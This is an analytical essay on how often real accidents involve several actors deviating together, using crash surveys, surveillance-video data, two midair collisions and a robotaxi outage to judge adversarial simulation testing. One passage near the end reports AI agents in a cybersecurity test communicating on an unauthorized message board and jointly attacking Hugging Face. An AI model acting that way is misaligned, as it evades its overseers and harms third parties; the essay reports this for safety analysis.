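Recordings of everyday traffic contain almost no crashes, so accident files are a better source for an engineer who doubts a simulated failure involving three disturbed drivers. The engineer can check how often real accidents have needed several people to deviate at once. The files provide only indirect evidence, because the people who compile them mostly want to know what went wrong and seldom count how many things had to go wrong together.

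### What crash statistics leave out

Nahorna (2024), in *Adversarial Black-Box Testing of Self-Driving Vehicle Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the common figure that human actions lead to about nine in ten serious road accidents. The best-known American source for such figures is a crash-causation survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its investigators assigned each crash one "critical reason", usually the last failure before the crash. They also noted other factors, but the quoted percentages are based only on the critical reason.

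When each crash is assigned only one reason, the shares for drivers, vehicles and roads add up to 100 percent, and no crash can be recorded as the joint result of two drivers' behavior. In the middle-lane crash, an investigator would probably pick the tested car's short following distance or the hard braking ahead. The neighboring drivers who closed the gaps would not be counted, whether or not they had conspired.

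Counts of the vehicles in each crash have a similar gap because they normally include only vehicles that hit something or were hit. In the middle-lane crash, those are the tested car and the car ahead, so it would be recorded as an ordinary rear-end collision. Pileups cause the opposite error, since one hard stop can add ten vehicles to the count.

A list of the contributors to each crash would be more useful to an engineer. Wachi could find them by rerunning a simulated crash, but investigators of a real crash have to infer them.

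### Crashes on surveillance video

Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to such a list in *RCG*. They started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of road accidents, kept roughly 144 crashes, and used image-recognition software to estimate how everyone involved had moved. They then labeled the 385 road users by hand as 155 aggressors, 162 recipients and 68 bystanders.

That is about 1.08 aggressors per crash. If every crash had at least one aggressor, at most 11 of the 144 (8 percent) had more than one.

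Stoler and colleagues marked 117 individual maneuvers in these videos as unsafe. In 83 of them, the road user carried on without reacting, and the other 34 were unsafe swerves or unsafe braking. Most of the dangerous conduct was therefore a failure to react, which does not require the timing that coordination does.

Several vehicles can still leave their normal paths together. In one of the videos, a car cuts in, the driver behind swerves to avoid it, and a third driver swerves and brakes to avoid the second. A behavior model in which drivers react to one another would assign a low probability only to the cut-in, while a model that ignored the reactions would penalize all three deviations separately and make the crash look staged.

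The 8 percent figure comes from a selected sample. Stoler and colleagues discarded videos of unavoidable collisions and favored ones in which people reacted in subtle ways. The middle-lane trap leaves the tested car no escape once the driver ahead brakes, so they might have discarded a real crash of that type.

Stoler and colleagues use the crashes to choose an attacker's path. They train a neural network on everyday driving and then on the crash videos, so that it learns which behaviors resemble real unsafe ones. A scenario generator then picks the candidate path that most resembles unsafe driving, whereas older generators might pick the one that came nearest to the tested car. Driving policies trained against these attackers did 9.2 percent better on average across seven test settings. Each scene has only one attacker, so the crash data make a single driver more believable but don't show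 whether several drivers would act together.

Nahorna trains one or several attackers in a two-dimensional simulator, selects some of the crashes they cause, searches accident records for real accidents that match, and writes a narrative for each match. A match shows that a crash of that general shape has happened, but not that the generator is realistic, because a generator that produced one believable crash for every 99 implausibly coordinated ones would also yield matches. A stricter comparison would count the contributors in every generated crash and compare the result with a count like the one from the videos.

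### The Überlingen collision

Aviation investigators do list joint causes in detail. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the two aircraft were at the same altitude on paths that crossed at right angles, and that one controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

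The controller was working two stations with two radio frequencies because his colleague had gone to rest, a habit that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance on the radar system that night had switched off the direct phone lines to neighboring control centers and, without his knowledge, the visual warning of conflicts. The backup phone had a fault. He spent much of the last five minutes on a delayed Airbus, partly because he could not reach its destination airport by phone. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried to call, but could not get through.

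The Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The two TCAS units had coordinated properly, unlike the ACAS X units in the simulated three-aircraft failure. The Boeing crew obeyed. The Tupolev crew had already started to descend and continued, although one of the pilots questioned this twice. After that, the BFU writes, "the outcome was left to chance". The aircraft were closing at about 360 meters per second, so if either had been half a second later, they would have missed.

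In the final minute, the controller acted late and the Tupolev crew followed his instruction instead of TCAS. These mistakes were connected. The BFU assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

The search in the ACAS X experiments could not have found this collision, because its simulated pilots always end up obeying the advisory. The Tupolev crew flew against theirs for more than half a minute because of an instruction from the ground, and the simulator does not include such instructions.

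### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter hit a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, and 67 people died. The helicopter was on a route that followed the east bank of the Potomac River, under the approach to one of the runways. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), presented its analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. A helicopter over the east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a landing airplane, and less if it strayed toward the middle of the river.

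One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, 12 aircraft by 90 seconds before the collision. He had asked the jet to switch to the runway whose approach crossed the helicopter's route. When he told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to that runway, they missed the word "circling" because of poor reception. They replied that they could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by sight, at night and against the city lights. He later told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

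NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* attributes the accident to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for where it placed the helicopter route, not reviewing the route regularly and ignoring warnings about it, and to an air traffic system that relied too much on pilots keeping apart by eye. The NTSB also names as causes the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airplane, the overloaded tower team, and the Army's failure to teach its pilots how far their altimeters could be off. It lists an unsustainable rate of arrivals and poor sharing of safety data among the contributing factors. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) describes many of these failures as "each perhaps benign on their own".

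Sorting the faults by when they arose brings out what the two accidents have in common.

| | Already in place | Happened in the last minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | One controller at night; visual warning and phone lines off; backup phone faulty; unclear rules on whether TCAS outranks a controller | Delayed Airbus; late instruction; descent against TCAS; overlapping radio messages |
| Washington | Route under the approach; combined controller positions; separate radio frequencies for helicopters and airplanes; no TCAS instructions below 900 feet; frequent false alerts in the tower | Change of runway; lost and blocked words; helicopter above its maximum altitude; failure to keep clear by eye |

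NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) quotes Homendy as saying that the conditions for the tragedy "were in place long before" that night. Both accidents look like a dangerous starting arrangement followed by a few ordinary mistakes. The usual likelihood penalty ignores the starting arrangement, so it would miss most of this. AdvScene's search for dangerous starting arrangements imitates these accidents better than a search that makes three drivers close in together.

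Investigators can test some of the factors in an accident by simulation. The NTSB replayed the Washington encounter with the airplane version of ACAS X on the jet. As currently designed, that system too would have given no instruction so close to the ground. When investigators allowed it to give instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 percent. This one change to the equipment would probably have prevented the accident, even though many people had contributed to it.

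### Why an accident looks impossible afterward

RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* expresses the usual astonishment that the two aircraft collided on a clear night, with no others in that part of the upper airspace, even though both crews had TCAS and saw each other.

Such accidents are astonishing partly because people look at one combination of faults when many others could also have caused an accident. Suppose a control center has 20 possible faults, each present on one night in 100 independently of the rest, and any four of them together cause an accident. A particular set of four occurs once in 100 million nights, or about once in 270,000 years. But there are 4,845 sets of four, so at least one occurs about once in 64 years. Among 100 such centers, there would be an accident roughly every eight months. The investigators of each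 one would accurately describe a combination that nobody should expect to see again.

Faults can also share a cause. The same maintenance work took away the visual warning and the direct phone lines at Zurich. Multiplying their separate probabilities would wrongly treat the two losses as independent, as in the earlier example of three drivers braking at the same debris. Control centers presumably prefer to do such work at night because there is little traffic, which is also why one controller could go to rest.

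A more detailed accident report describes a less probable event, because each added circumstance lowers the probability of that exact story without making a collision any less likely. For example, the Boeing's copilot had gone to the lavatory less than a minute before the TCAS instruction. This delayed the crew's radio report, and nobody can tell whether an earlier one would have helped.

Before the collision at Reagan National, a working group from the tower had marked the spot where the aircraft later collided as a danger area and had proposed moving or removing that part of the route.

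### One event, many robotaxis

In real traffic, many actors sometimes deviate at the same moment. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo explained, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a remote employee to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

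GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 robotaxi stops of two minutes or longer and about 60 cars that people had to remove by hand. Six cars blocked one intersection, and seven blocked a street elsewhere.

The dark signals prompted all the cars to send requests, and the same remote staff had to answer them. As a made-up example, suppose the staff can handle ten requests a minute and normally get two, so no car waits. If the outage raises the rate to 20 a minute, the backlog after an hour is 600 requests, and a car that asks then will stand still for an hour. A simulation that drew each car's delay independently from data on ordinary days would almost never show six cars stuck at one crossing.

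Weather can do the same. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams during a November 2026 storm because they could not get through flooded streets.

A fleet's operator is also something close to a joint controller. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m. on the day of the power cut. Waymo's chief executive later told the mayor that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base. One company decision had moved them all. When the disturbed actors in a simulation are cars of one fleet, joint control is therefore a reasonable model for some of their behavior, and giving each car its own random numbers needs justification.

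### Acting together on purpose

People can also trap another driver deliberately. In a staged crash that insurance investigators call the "swoop and squat", one car brakes suddenly in front of the victim while an accomplice cuts in or drives alongside to prevent an escape. This is nearly the same as the middle-lane crash, and it shows that real drivers can manage the timing if they have a plan and a motive. It doesn't show how often three strangers would do so.

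Hostility toward driverless cars has usually needed less skill. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized driverless cars by setting traffic cones on their hoods, which took one person and one cone per car. Organizing the campaign increased the number of cars that stopped, but no single attempt depended on it. A test for this threat would need one pedestrian with perturbed behavior per car and a common cause that makes many pedestrians act in the same week.

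AI agents have coordinated on a much larger scale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI systems, examined the agents' behavior. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

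One of the agents orchestrated a significant fraction of the surrounding activity. A single internal model carried out most of the work, so the agents were not strangers to one another as commuters are. They started in separate environments but ended up sharing information, which in the terms used for adversaries is a move from separate views toward pooled observations. Simulating several copies of one AI model as independent adversaries therefore requires a strong assumption, which has failed at least once in a setting whose designers meant to keep the agents apart.

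### Near misses that nobody counted

None of these cases shows how often the same conditions lead to harm. To estimate that rate, an engineer would also need to know how often the conditions occurred together harmlessly, and the Washington investigation shows how poor such counts can be even in closely monitored airspace.

Pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near Reagan National. Position data show the two kinds of aircraft coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 390 times a month. Most of those encounters were probably not near misses, but radar records of two helicopter routes contain 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025. Homendy notes that voluntary reports probably miss some events.

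An automatic system flagged 874 possible safety events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near mid-air collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same years. The count of close encounters therefore depends on who classifies them. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and to publish a database of them.

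Dramatic incidents get far more attention than routine ones. Videos of stranded robotaxis spread widely after the power cut, but the 7,000 uneventful crossings made no news. Investigators examined the Hugging Face agents because an attack had happened, and there has been no comparable inquiry into groups of agents that never cooperated.

Published investigations can greatly inflate an engineer's impression of how common joint failures are. Suppose that one accident in 100 needs several people to deviate, and that such accidents are 20 times as likely as others to receive a long public investigation. Then about one in six published investigations will describe a joint failure, and someone who learned about accidents only from these reports would overestimate the share of joint failures nearly 17-fold. A survey that records one critical reason per crash would have the opposite problem, because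 its readers would never see a joint failure.
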